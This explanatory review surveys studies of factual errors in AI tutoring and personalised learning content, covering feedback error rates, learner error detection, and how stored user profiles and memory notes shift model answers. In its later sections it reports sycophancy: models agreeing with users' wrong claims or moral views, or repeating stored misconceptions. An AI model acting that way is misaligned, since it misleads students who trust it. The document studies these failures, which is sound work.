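Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, individually checked the comments that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote on 70 University of Munich students' answers to a practice exam in introductory statistics. For each exercise, the model received the question, the student's answer, the scoring guidelines and the correct solution. The researchers still found errors in 167 of 2,389 comments, or 7 percent. They defined errors broadly, including anything likely to mislead or confuse a first-semester student.

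About 11 percent of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3 percent of comments on right answers. The model has more to explain when an answer is wrong, and the students who give wrong answers most need the explanation.

Two exercises accounted for more than a third of the errors, even though GPT-4 had the correct solution to each. In one, the exam had introduced a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the old one, so 34 students received wrong information about the quartiles, the values that divide data into quarters. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, but in 30 comments GPT-4 treated it as the number of children.

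In ten cases, GPT-4 marked students wrong for correctly answering that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, probably because the solution it had received gave the figure as 30 cents. It also invented some details, such as birds and fish in a question about owners of dogs and cats. Six comments on measures of correlation omitted that Spearman's coefficient suits ranked data.

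### The LearnLM trial in UK classrooms

Errors were far rarer in the smaller trial that Eedi ran in 2025, where human tutors supervised an AI model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, describes a seven-week study of 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The students used Eedi's platform in their usual maths lessons. The model, LearnLM, was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching.

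The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive prewritten hints. When one of them got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform showed a hint about the misconception behind that answer. The other 74 students got a chat with a tutor instead. The platform randomly assigned the tutor in each chat either to write the messages alone or to approve, edit or replace each message drafted by LearnLM. Students saw the same screen either way.

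LearnLM's instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer, the correct solution, an explanation of the likely misconception, and the student's year group and predicted score. The model was also instructed to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and not give away the answer.

| Support after a mistake | Correct on retrying the same question | Correct on any later attempt in the unit | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
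|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The retry repeated a question that the student had just discussed, so the first question of the next unit is a better sign of learning. On that question, students with LearnLM did 10 percentage points better than students with hints, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their 5.5-point lead over students with a human tutor is less certain, with a 95 percent range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. All these results are for a model and a tutor working together, so they don't show what LearnLM would achieve alone. The hints also addressed the student's own misconception, so the trial compared two kinds of tailored help and didn't test tailored help against untailored help.

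Tutors approved 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. The most common reason for a change, in 44 percent of cases, was pacing, as LearnLM would often keep questioning a student who already had the answer and wanted to move on. A third of the changes clarified facts or context. When tutors later reviewed all the changed drafts, they found nothing harmful and only five factual errors, or 0.14 percent of all drafts.

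One of the five gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another contained the Chinese word for "triangle", which is more a language slip than a factual error. In the remaining three, LearnLM misstated details of the exchange. It referred to three numbers when there were two, mixed up the options "impossible" and "certain", and took a student's answer to be 0.3 when it was 0.5. None of the five taught a false rule of mathematics, though misquoting a student's answer could easily have confused her.

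The true number of errors may be higher, because the reviewers looked only at drafts that tutors had changed and would have missed any mistake in a draft that a tutor approved. If the approved drafts contained errors as often as the changed ones did, there would have been about 20 in total, or 0.54 percent, still far below the 7 percent in Munich.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What the model wrote | Who looked for faults | Share with a fault |
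|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | New maths word problems with solutions | Another model | 5% to 36%, depending on the model |
| Herklotz and colleagues | Feedback on statistics answers | Two of the researchers | 7% |
| Qian and colleagues | Feedback on computing assignments | Another model | 0.5% to 19.5%, depending on the model |
| LearnLM trial | Short maths tutoring messages | Tutors, among changed drafts only | 0.14% |

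Error rates can differ widely between models, even on the same task. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, had ten models each write 200 pieces of feedback on the same kind of computing assignments. An automated reviewer flagged a contradiction or false claim in 19.5 percent of the feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, but in only 0.5 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are rough, because the reviewer's labels for such faults matched human labels only 81 percent of the time. Still, the reviewer's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a nearly fortyfold gap. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore greatly increase its error rate.

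The error rate also depends on what the model has to write. A tutor's question such as "What is 2x − 10x?" contains almost no factual claims, whereas a paragraph on interpreting a regression contains several. This probably helps explain LearnLM's low error rate, since its messages were mostly short questions.

Asher and colleagues point out that explaining a known mistake takes a single reply, while a tutor in conversation must keep inferring what a student understands from very short messages. By that reasoning, LearnLM had the harder job. But Eedi's multiple-choice questions had already linked each wrong answer to a likely misconception, so LearnLM didn't have to diagnose the first mistake. The Munich students, in contrast, often wrote answers in their own words. LearnLM also received no information about earlier tutoring sessions, and *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found in simulations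 that stored history can introduce errors.

The researchers also counted different things as errors. The Munich team included explanations that were merely misleading for beginners, Christ and colleagues included poor wording, and Eedi's tutors looked for outright factual errors. Some of the models are now old, and current ones may do better on the same tasks. These rates therefore can't be treated as the error rate of tailored content in general, or used to work out how many errors the same model would make without tailoring.

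### From a rare error to a likely one

Even a very low error rate can add up over a school year. A student who reads about 14 unsupervised messages a week would read about 500 over a 36-week year. If 5 in 3,617 messages contain an error and the errors are independent, that student would have a roughly 50 percent chance of seeing at least one error (1 − (1 − 5/3,617)^500 ≈ 0.50). In the trial, tutors fixed all five errors before any student saw them.

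Five errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 error in 2,200 messages to 1 in 310, so the chance of at least one error in 500 messages could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. At the 7 percent rate from Munich, a student would have a 50 percent chance of seeing an error after ten comments.

In practice, errors cluster rather than occurring independently. In Munich, 13 of the 38 exercises produced no faulty feedback, while one misled 34 students. With such clustering, some students see several errors and others none, so fewer students are affected than calculated. But one badly worded exercise can then mislead half a class in the same way, and whether anyone corrects it depends partly on whether the students notice.

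### Vivid details and misleading analogies

A tailored example can also hinder learning even when everything in it is true. Psychologists use the term "seductive details" for interesting additions that are irrelevant to what the student is supposed to learn. In the rebound example, the player's push on the floor is relevant, but the score, the crowd and her record for the season are seductive details.

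*Keep it Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) combined the results of earlier experiments on seductive details. According to *Seductive details*, a research summary from Australian Catholic University, the analysis covered 68 effects from 58 studies and found small to moderate harm to learning. An older analysis of 39 effects also found harm. The simplest explanation is that the details draw attention away from the main idea. They may also take up working memory or make it harder to see how the important points fit together.

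*Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020), a Washington State University article about the analysis, reports that seductive details did more harm on paper than in digital formats. That is mildly reassuring, since students usually read AI lessons on a screen. But the harm was also greater when the detail was next to a relevant diagram or stayed in view the whole time, as a themed picture beside an explanation would.

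No study seems to have directly tested seductive details in AI-written text. The nearest, *GenAIReading* (2025), added AI-generated summaries and pictures to a text and found that scores on a test after reading rose by 1.25 to 7.5 percent. These additions were relevant to the text, so the result doesn't show what irrelevant ones would do. A direct test would give students the same explanation with a plain example, a tailored example, or a tailored example plus irrelevant details about their hobby.

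AI-personalised problems don't have to contain much distracting detail. In Walkington and colleagues' study, the tailored problems averaged 50 words and the originals 48. But ten student comments asked for longer or more detailed stories, so a system that simply followed students' wishes could add detail that distracts them.

Analogies carry a different risk because they are useful only up to a point. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), teachers tried analogies from a language model in real lessons. A physics teacher reported that a class taught with them scored nearly 20 percent higher on a ten-question homework than a class taught without them. A biology teacher found that a comparison with stacked wool helped students understand how proteins fold. These reports are promising, but the physics teacher compared only two classes, so other differences between the students could explain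 the gap. The physics teacher also expected analogies to help less with highly abstract ideas.

Comparing a folded protein to a pile of wool can mislead students who carry the comparison too far. Wool can be piled up in any shape, whereas a given protein usually folds into one particular shape, and its function depends on that shape. A student might therefore conclude that the folds are accidental. She could still do well on homework that doesn't cover why the shape matters, so a higher average score wouldn't rule out this kind of misunderstanding.

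Turning an explanation into a story can mislead in a similar way. Science-Education-Research's *An unfortunate reaction to Newton's third law* criticises the traditional terms "action" and "reaction" because they suggest that one force comes before the other. A model that describes a player pushing on the floor and the floor then pushing back would suggest the same delay, although the two forces begin and end together.

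## Whether learners notice errors, and what errors do to learning

A false statement does less damage if the student recognises it as false. A physics lesson might wrongly state that the floor's push on a jumping basketball player equals her weight. A student who understood forces well enough to spot the mistake would have little need for the lesson. Other students could look the claim up, but people seldom check a statement they have no reason to doubt.

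People usually argue that errors in teaching material are worse for novices because checking a claim takes knowledge that novices lack. If this is right, people who know less about a subject should notice fewer errors and be harmed more by the ones they miss.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' own accounts of AI errors, describes students who caught obvious errors, such as nonexistent references, in familiar subjects but probably missed subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects. These accounts are weak evidence about missed errors because students can't report errors they never noticed. To measure how often students notice errors, researchers have to know where the errors are.

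### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. Their 177 participants, a mix of college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot anything, consult an online textbook or use search engines. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus by using it.

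Participants had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for participants whose chatbot made none.

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. That approach doesn't help someone who knows little about the topic or already believes something false. Others assumed the chatbot knew better because it sounded fluent and confident. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

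Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, whereas practice accuracy fell more among women and people who knew less statistics. The novice argument predicts the effect of prior knowledge but doesn't explain the difference between women and men.

The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the errors, although that alone could hardly explain a gap of at least 30 points. A bigger limitation is that participants could still see the false statement while they solved the practice problems. Anyone who followed it got the problem wrong, but might have forgotten the statement a week later. Li and colleagues still concluded that undetected errors harmed both learning and people's confidence in their own ability.

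### Gains from feedback that was always wrong

An experiment from the same conference seems to contradict this. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve maths problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, one received feedback with errors in half of the messages, one received feedback with errors in every message, and one received no feedback.

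Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly from pre-test to post-test, as did learners with accurate feedback, and both groups gained more than learners without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues think the learners with always-wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. These learners spent more time on the tasks and felt more confused than learners without feedback, and people rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained.

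Learners who knew more maths were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no detectable difference to how much people learned. The novice argument predicts only the first of these results.

Steinbach and colleagues report no significant gain for the group with errors in half of its feedback. This is harder to explain, because if accurate feedback helps and struggling with wrong feedback also helps, a mixture should help too. Perhaps people soon learn to distrust a source that is always wrong but keep being misled by one that is right half the time. The result could also be due to chance, as the groups averaged only 63 people. The explanation matters because real tutors also mix right and wrong statements, though with far fewer wrong ones.

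The experiment's published summary is inconsistent about whether learners found wrong feedback useful. Steinbach and colleagues write in one sentence that the always-wrong group rated its feedback as more useful than the other feedback groups rated theirs, and in another that usefulness declined as errors increased.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, while Steinbach and colleagues found that always-wrong feedback had an advantage over no feedback. Wrong feedback could be better than none and still worse than accurate feedback. Steinbach and colleagues don't mention a significant difference between accurate and always-wrong feedback, but their groups were so small that they could easily have missed a moderate one.

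They also tested different things. The maths learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, so their gains may not extend to new problems. Seeing a question twice can raise scores by itself, but that doesn't explain why learners without feedback gained less, since they also saw the questions twice.

The maths errors may also have been easier to spot. A student who reads in feedback that (x + 3)² = x² + 9 can put in x = 1 and get 16 on one side and 10 on the other. A false definition in statistics often can't be tested so quickly. The maths learners had also tried the problems themselves, so they could compare the feedback with their own answers. Someone who asks a chatbot what a statistical term means may have nothing to compare the reply with.

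Seeing the correct answer might also protect learners. In the experiment on constraint equations, people did not reliably learn more from explanations than from the correct equation alone. Asher and colleagues suggest that novices may gain as much from comparing their own answer with the correct one as from an explanation, which they may not yet be able to follow. If so, a faulty explanation beside a correct answer would do little harm. This could explain the gains from always-wrong feedback if those learners also saw correct answers, but Steinbach and colleagues do not say in their summary whether they did.

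### Wrong answers marked as right

In an earlier study of automatic grading, seeing a correct answer did not protect students from the effects of grading errors. For *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) recruited students from an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois and asked them to explain in plain English what short pieces of Python code do. A grading program, much simpler than a language model, marked each explanation right or wrong and showed examples of correct answers in either case. To produce enough grading errors, the researchers had the program mark certain questions right, and others wrong, whatever the student wrote. Students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions.

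The researchers interviewed 29 of the students while they worked. Another 36 took an online survey, which was closer to ordinary homework. The table covers only the incorrect explanations.

| Setting | Program's mark | Student recognised that the answer was wrong | Correct on the altered question | Median time on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Wrong | 68% | 37% | 26 seconds |
| Interview | Right (an error) | 32% | 28% | 26 seconds |
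| Survey | Wrong | 77% | 32% | 9 seconds |
| Survey | Right (an error) | 4% | 10% | 7 seconds |

Many students skimmed or skipped the model answers once the program told them they were right. Others seemed reluctant to admit a mistake after the program accepted their answer. Marking a right answer wrong did less consistent harm. It lowered later scores in the survey but not in the interviews, perhaps because interviewees had to explain their thinking.

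The best way to reconcile the chatbot and maths experiments may be to consider whether the error contradicted what the student already believed. A student has more reason to look again at an error that contradicts her than at one that agrees with her, which also explains why a tutor that goes along with a misconception is so hard to catch.

The survey figures probably understate how much students noticed. The researchers counted an error as noticed only if the student reported it, and 17 of the 36 survey participants later said they hadn't reported every grading error they spotted. The 15 percent in the statistics experiment may be too low for the same reason. But even in the interviews, where the researchers asked about every answer, students recognised only about a third of the wrong answers the program had accepted.

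The grading study also complicates the novice argument. Students who expected an A noticed these errors less often than students who expected lower grades, and their later scores fell further. They may have been more confident in their wrong answers, and general ability doesn't help much when a student is confident about a mistaken belief.

Even people with expert knowledge don't always challenge errors. In an experiment covered by The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, teachers reviewed identical student work with a score labelled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. When the score was too harsh, the resulting unfairness was 22 percent larger under the AI label. The label made no significant difference when the score was too generous.

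### Judging AI answers on request and during an assignment

People do much better when asked to look for errors. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. Students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9 percent) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1 percent). One passage of the paper describes students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, which contradicts these counts.

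These students had at least started a course in the relevant physics, and they knew that any of the solutions might be wrong. In a lesson, most statements are true and nobody asks students to judge each one. Suppose a student who misjudges answers at the same rates reads 100 comments, of which 7 are wrong, the same share as in the Munich statistics exam. She would reject 6 or 7 of the wrong comments, but also about 20 of the 93 right ones. About three quarters of her rejections would be mistaken, and after a few weeks she might reasonably stop checking.

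Students who used AI tools more frequently were less accurate at judging the solutions (rank correlation −0.36). In the statistics experiment, by contrast, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Four problems and 38 students are too few to establish which pattern is typical.

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 237 university students took a short game theory course. Of these, 158 could use GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while studying. The researchers recorded what students did with wrong answers while working on an assignment. On the first problem, about a third of those with access sought or used an answer from the model before making a serious attempt. By the last problem, more than 80 percent did.

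GPT-4o was reliable on the easy game theory problems and much less so on the medium and hard ones. Students also corrected its wrong answers much less often on the medium and hard problems than on the easy ones. Even on easy problems, most corrections matched a later, correct reply from the model, so fewer came from the students' own checking. One student wrote the right answer, received a wrong one from GPT-4o and switched to it.

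Students also left more of GPT-4o's correct answers unused on the medium and hard problems. They may have been worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on those problems, rather than more trusting. Time pressure could also explain some of this, since students had 20 minutes for the assignment and felt this was too short.

Students who corrected the model's errors scored higher on a later exam without AI, but correcting errors may not be why. Yi and colleagues didn't assign students to do it, and those with more prior knowledge were more likely to question the model or try a problem first. Newer models made fewer mistakes on the same assignment, which should help, but students who had used GPT-4o became less worried about inaccurate AI answers than the control group did. If better models have the same effect, students may check less as the remaining errors become harder to find.

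### Warnings and other aids to checking

The simplest remedy is to warn learners that the AI can make mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a warning with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising systems of linear equations with hints from a cartoon fox. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others were told only to pay careful attention to its messages.

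Students who had read the warning asked for more hints, 1.09 per problem-solving step compared with 0.75, even though the extra hints came from the same fox. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that these students may have wanted to clarify doubtful guidance, or may have become less sure of themselves. They didn't make fewer mistakes or spend significantly more time on each step.

The experiment can't show whether the warning helps students catch errors, because people had written all of Maddox's hints in advance and the hints contained no errors. It also doesn't show an effect on learning, since cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test.

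Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot that made errors. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors, perhaps because there was less text to hide them, but did not lead learners to consult other resources more. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

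The mixed result makes sense, because a chatbot that sounds uncertain in every reply gives learners no clue about which replies are wrong, and they may use it less even when it is right. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal of uncertainty needs to be more credible and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need something else to keep them engaged. A chatbot that expressed doubt only when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful, but it would need a good estimate of its own reliability.

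Students might also check a claim by asking the model again. This can catch errors that appear only in some answers, but not errors the model makes every time. When Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 questions from a standard mechanics test, 100 times each, the model chose the same wrong option every time on two of them. Challenging the model is no safer. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* points out that the model may repeat the error or apologise and appear to accept the correction, and a student can't tell whether the new answer is better or just agrees with them.

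A reliable answer key is a better check, if students read it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a computing student said that some code removed everything except strings, and an AI tutor accepted this answer even though the code removed the strings. The student noticed the mistake only when the tutor showed model answers, but was not much bothered and called it "expected". Other students in the study also tended to excuse a tutor's mistakes, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected them. This tolerance may leave students no more careful with the tutor's next reply.

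Tiffany Li, the lead researcher on the chatbot studies, suggests introducing chatbots only after students have first encountered a topic, for example when the class is preparing for a test. Students would then have some knowledge to check the chatbot's answers against. But they would go without that help when they are most likely to be stuck. The grading study also shows that students who have learned something wrongly can be harder to warn than students who know they are unsure.

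### Whether personal fit makes errors harder to notice

Some of the tools in these experiments responded to a student's own question or answer, but none of the experiments varied how closely the content was tailored to the learner. Tailoring could make learners more or less likely to notice errors, but any claim about its effect is an inference from these results.

Students should find it easier to spot mistakes about a setting they know, as when seventh-graders objected to tax in a video game. But knowing basketball won't help a fan judge whether the physics in a basketball problem is right, and she could even trust the physics more because the basketball details are right. People who trusted the statistics chatbot reported fewer of its errors, so tailoring that increases trust would probably make students check less, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

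Errors in personalised text are less likely to be reported when only one student reads each version. When a whole class reads the same text, only one student has to notice an error and tell the teacher. If each of 30 students had an independent 15 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.85^30, or about 99 percent, compared with 15 percent if the error appeared in only one student's version. The 99 percent figure is too high for a real class, because classmates share many of the same gaps and misconceptions, but a class would still usually catch more errors than one student reading alone.

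## How a stored profile can change the facts in an answer

A model may answer a question correctly for a user it knows nothing about, but answer the same question wrongly for a student because of something she told it months earlier. Textbooks can also contain false claims, but they can't make this kind of error because every reader gets the same text.

### The same question with and without a history

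*When Personalization Misleads* calls this a personalisation-induced hallucination and defines it by comparing two answers to one question. Let x be the question, u the information about the user, and y* the correct answer. Let A(x) be the model's most probable answer to the question alone, and A(x, u) its most probable answer when it also has the user information. The error occurs when

A(x) = y* but A(x, u) ≠ y*.

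Suppose a student in London once told her AI tutor that summer comes when Earth is nearest the Sun. Months later she asks why summers are hot. Without her history, the model explains that the northern half of the planet tilts towards the Sun in June, so the sunlight is more direct and the days are longer. If the model has her history, it repeats her mistake, although Earth is actually closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter.

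If a student repeats a mistaken belief in a new question and the model agrees with it, the cause could be pressure in the conversation rather than her stored profile, since such pressure also affects models without a memory. If the model uses a stored note about the belief to remind her of the mistake and correct it, it is using the profile as a teacher would want.

The definition covers only cases where a user's history makes a right answer wrong. A history can also correct a wrong answer, so the number of these errors doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls overall.

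### A shift inside the model

A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Adding a user's history changes those numbers. *When Personalization Misleads* writes the change as v = h(x, u) − h(x), where h is the internal state, x is the prompt and u is the user's history. It proposes that v is not independent of the directions in which the model stores facts.

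A toy model with two numbers shows why this would matter. Suppose the first number determines how the model explains summer, with positive values giving "tilt" (correct) and negative values giving "distance" (wrong), and the second determines how chatty the answer is. The model starts at (2, 0). A history that shifts it by (0, 3) makes the answer chattier but keeps it correct. A history that shifts it by (−3, 3) moves it to (−1, 3), which makes the answer just as chatty but wrong. Real models have thousands of these numbers, and nobody can label them so neatly.

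The researchers compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, when it answered with and without a history. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was lower when the personalised answer was false than when it was true (p < .001). This fits the theory but is weak support for it, because a false answer contains different words from a true one and would probably have a different internal state whatever caused the error.

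They also found that a history made the correct answer less probable mainly in the model's later layers, the last stages of its processing. This helps locate the effect but doesn't show that facts and preferences share directions.

### PFQABench and its remedy

To measure the problem, the researchers built PFQABench, a set of 1,000 questions for 500 users with long conversation histories. Half are personal questions that the model can answer only from the user's history. The other half are factual questions, one per user, whose answers are the same for everyone.

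The researchers deliberately chose confusing factual questions. For each user, they looked for questions that resembled the user's past conversations but could not be answered from them, then drew one from the 100 closest matches. The results therefore show how models perform on difficult cases, but are weak evidence of how often an ordinary student would meet such an error.

The researchers tested three small open models with four ways of supplying the history. The models answered between 9 and 40 percent of the factual questions correctly. For one method, the researchers also varied the amount of history, and scores fell as it increased. However, the main results don't include scores for the same models without a history, so we can't attribute all the wrong answers to personalisation.

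The instructions may also have lowered the scores. Several prompts included an instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history", but that history didn't contain the answers to the factual questions. If a model followed this instruction and replied that the answer wasn't there, its reply would have counted as wrong.

The proposed remedy, steering, changes the model's internal state while it answers. A small classifier first estimates the risk that the history is interfering with a fact. Hard steering removes the history's effect when the risk is high. Soft steering shifts the state slightly towards the pattern typical of factual answers if the risk is high, or away from it if the risk is low. Mixed steering uses soft steering at low risk and hard steering at high risk. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it received a written summary of the user.

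| Method | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Soft | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Hard | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% |

Hard steering restored most of the facts but lowered this model's score on the personal questions by almost 10 points. Mixed steering kept most of the gain with a much smaller drop, at most 3.6 points across all twelve combinations of model and method. Soft steering alone usually did little, so most of the benefit seems to come from switching the history off.

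A product could do something similar without access to the model's internal state by leaving the profile out of the prompt when a student asks a factual question. But it is hard to know when to do this. The researchers trained their classifier on factual questions where the history did harm and personal questions where it helped, so it may simply have learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. A request such as "explain the seasons using what I already know" is both factual and personal, and PFQABench doesn't test whether steering would work on such requests.

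### Small models as teachers and students

The same researchers also tested whether a personalised teacher passes its errors on to students. They simulated the whole lesson, using language models as both teachers and students. The students were two very small models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the teachers were four open models with 7 to 32 billion.

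Each student model played a curious middle-school pupil. It asked a teacher about questions it couldn't answer alone, followed up until it said it understood, and then gave a final answer. Students of personalised teachers were on average 10.5 percent less accurate (p = .016). Adding mixed steering to the personalised teachers recovered 7 percent.

The p-value reflects how consistent the drop was across eight pairs of teacher and student models. It doesn't measure how much people would vary, and the pairs weren't fully independent because each model appeared in several of them.

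A bigger problem is that the two kinds of teacher received different instructions. The researchers told the standard teacher to be factual, answer in detail and explain step by step as if to a beginner. They told the personalised teacher to answer concisely from the chat history. A student might well learn less from a short answer even if the history did no harm.

### When the memory stores a misconception

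In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of the student who is wrong about summer. For each of 398 difficult multiple-choice questions in science and medicine, they had a model invent a misconception that would lead to one particular wrong option, then had two models act out a conversation in which a user expressed it. They then gave GPT-5.2 the original question with either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it.

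With memory notes, GPT-5.2 changed between 2.6 and 3.7 percent of its initially correct answers to the user's error. With the whole conversation, it changed only 1.1 percent. When it answered again with no history, it still changed 1.3 percent to the same wrong option. The notes therefore added roughly one or two errors per 100 questions it could otherwise answer, and its overall accuracy fell from 87.9 percent to about 86 percent.

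This effect is much smaller than the PFQABench scores might suggest, even though every conversation contained a relevant misconception. School questions are also easier than these, so a strong model may be harder to mislead about the seasons. But an error that matches a student's own belief is harder for her to catch than a random one.

The effect was far larger for moral questions. With notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems, GPT-5.2 changed 41.2 percent of its initially correct moral judgements to the user's view, compared with 5.7 percent when it had the whole conversation. Factual answers seem to change less, perhaps because the model has firmer knowledge to weigh against the user's opinion.

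Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the step that turns a conversation into notes. Memory systems often save what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. For example, after a tutor explains that Earth's tilt causes the seasons, the saved note might read only "believes summer comes when Earth is nearest the Sun". In science conversations where the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate of changed answers fell to 1.3 to 1.5 percent, close to the rate with no history.

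Different notes also helped. In a separate set of runs, using Mem0 changed 4.3 percent of initially correct science answers to the user's error. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced this to 2.4 percent, and replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 1.3 percent. For the London student, a better note would record that she used to believe the distance explanation, that the tutor corrected her, and whether she then got a similar question right.

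The summaries had no way of updating old claims, so a tutor used all year could have notes from September and March that contradict each other. When the ordinary memory system received the assistant's replies, it often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's own beliefs.

Memory also helped when the notes contained a user's correct belief. The model then switched to the right answer on 38 to 43 percent of the science questions it had first got wrong. A tutor's memory could therefore improve its answers for students who are usually right and worsen them for students who are usually wrong, though nobody has tested this with real students.

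### Memory and agreement

Most research on memory measures agreement, which is easier to provoke than factual error. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of simulated ones. For two weeks, 38 US college students used the study's chatbot for their usual requests, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, such as one over whether it was wrong to ask a friend to wear a hairnet while cooking. They had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong.

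A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the person had done something wrong. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context, and how many percentage points it changed when the model received a student's conversations or a memory profile that a model had made from them.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
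| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No significant change | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile often had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by changing that instruction, without deleting any stored information. Unrelated conversations also raised agreement in three models, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, so some of the effect of real conversations may come from having a long text before the question.

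Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities more carefully in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. The messages varied in subject, stakes, how open the user seemed to correction, and the tactic used to win agreement, such as flattery or persistence. Before each message, they placed a matching profile, another user's profile, a long conversation, some combination of these, or nothing.

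Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with a claim that called for correction or doubt, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science, maths and coding lowered agreement by 1.5 points. The length of the text therefore can't explain the increase, unlike in Jain and colleagues' results for some models.

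The matching profile also had less effect when the unrelated conversation came between it and the message, with agreement only 2.4 points above the level with no context. A tutor that pastes a profile into the prompt just before each question might therefore do more harm than one that puts it at the start of a long lesson.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that their results measure how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often real users encounter the problem. They wrote each message to encourage the model to agree with that particular user, and only some of the messages concerned facts. Their average could therefore overstate the risk for a student who asks a neutral question about the seasons.

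*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found a more reassuring result for factual questions. Models gave more wrong answers when a user pushed for them, but adding a description of the user's age, education and personality did not consistently make this worse. With such a description, the models challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but were more open to the user's side in debates.

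Kelley and Riedl assigned these traits at random, so the descriptions were rarely relevant to the question. That may explain why their result is milder than the one for memory notes, which recorded the misconception that the next question tested. On this evidence, a profile that records that a student is 13 and likes football is less likely to introduce errors into a science answer than one that records her beliefs about science.

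### Facts that go missing

A profile can also make an answer worse without making any sentence in it false. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that stored style preferences can remove safety information from later, unrelated answers. A student who once asked for short explanations might similarly stop seeing conditions such as "if air resistance is small enough to ignore". She could not tell that a longer answer would have included them.

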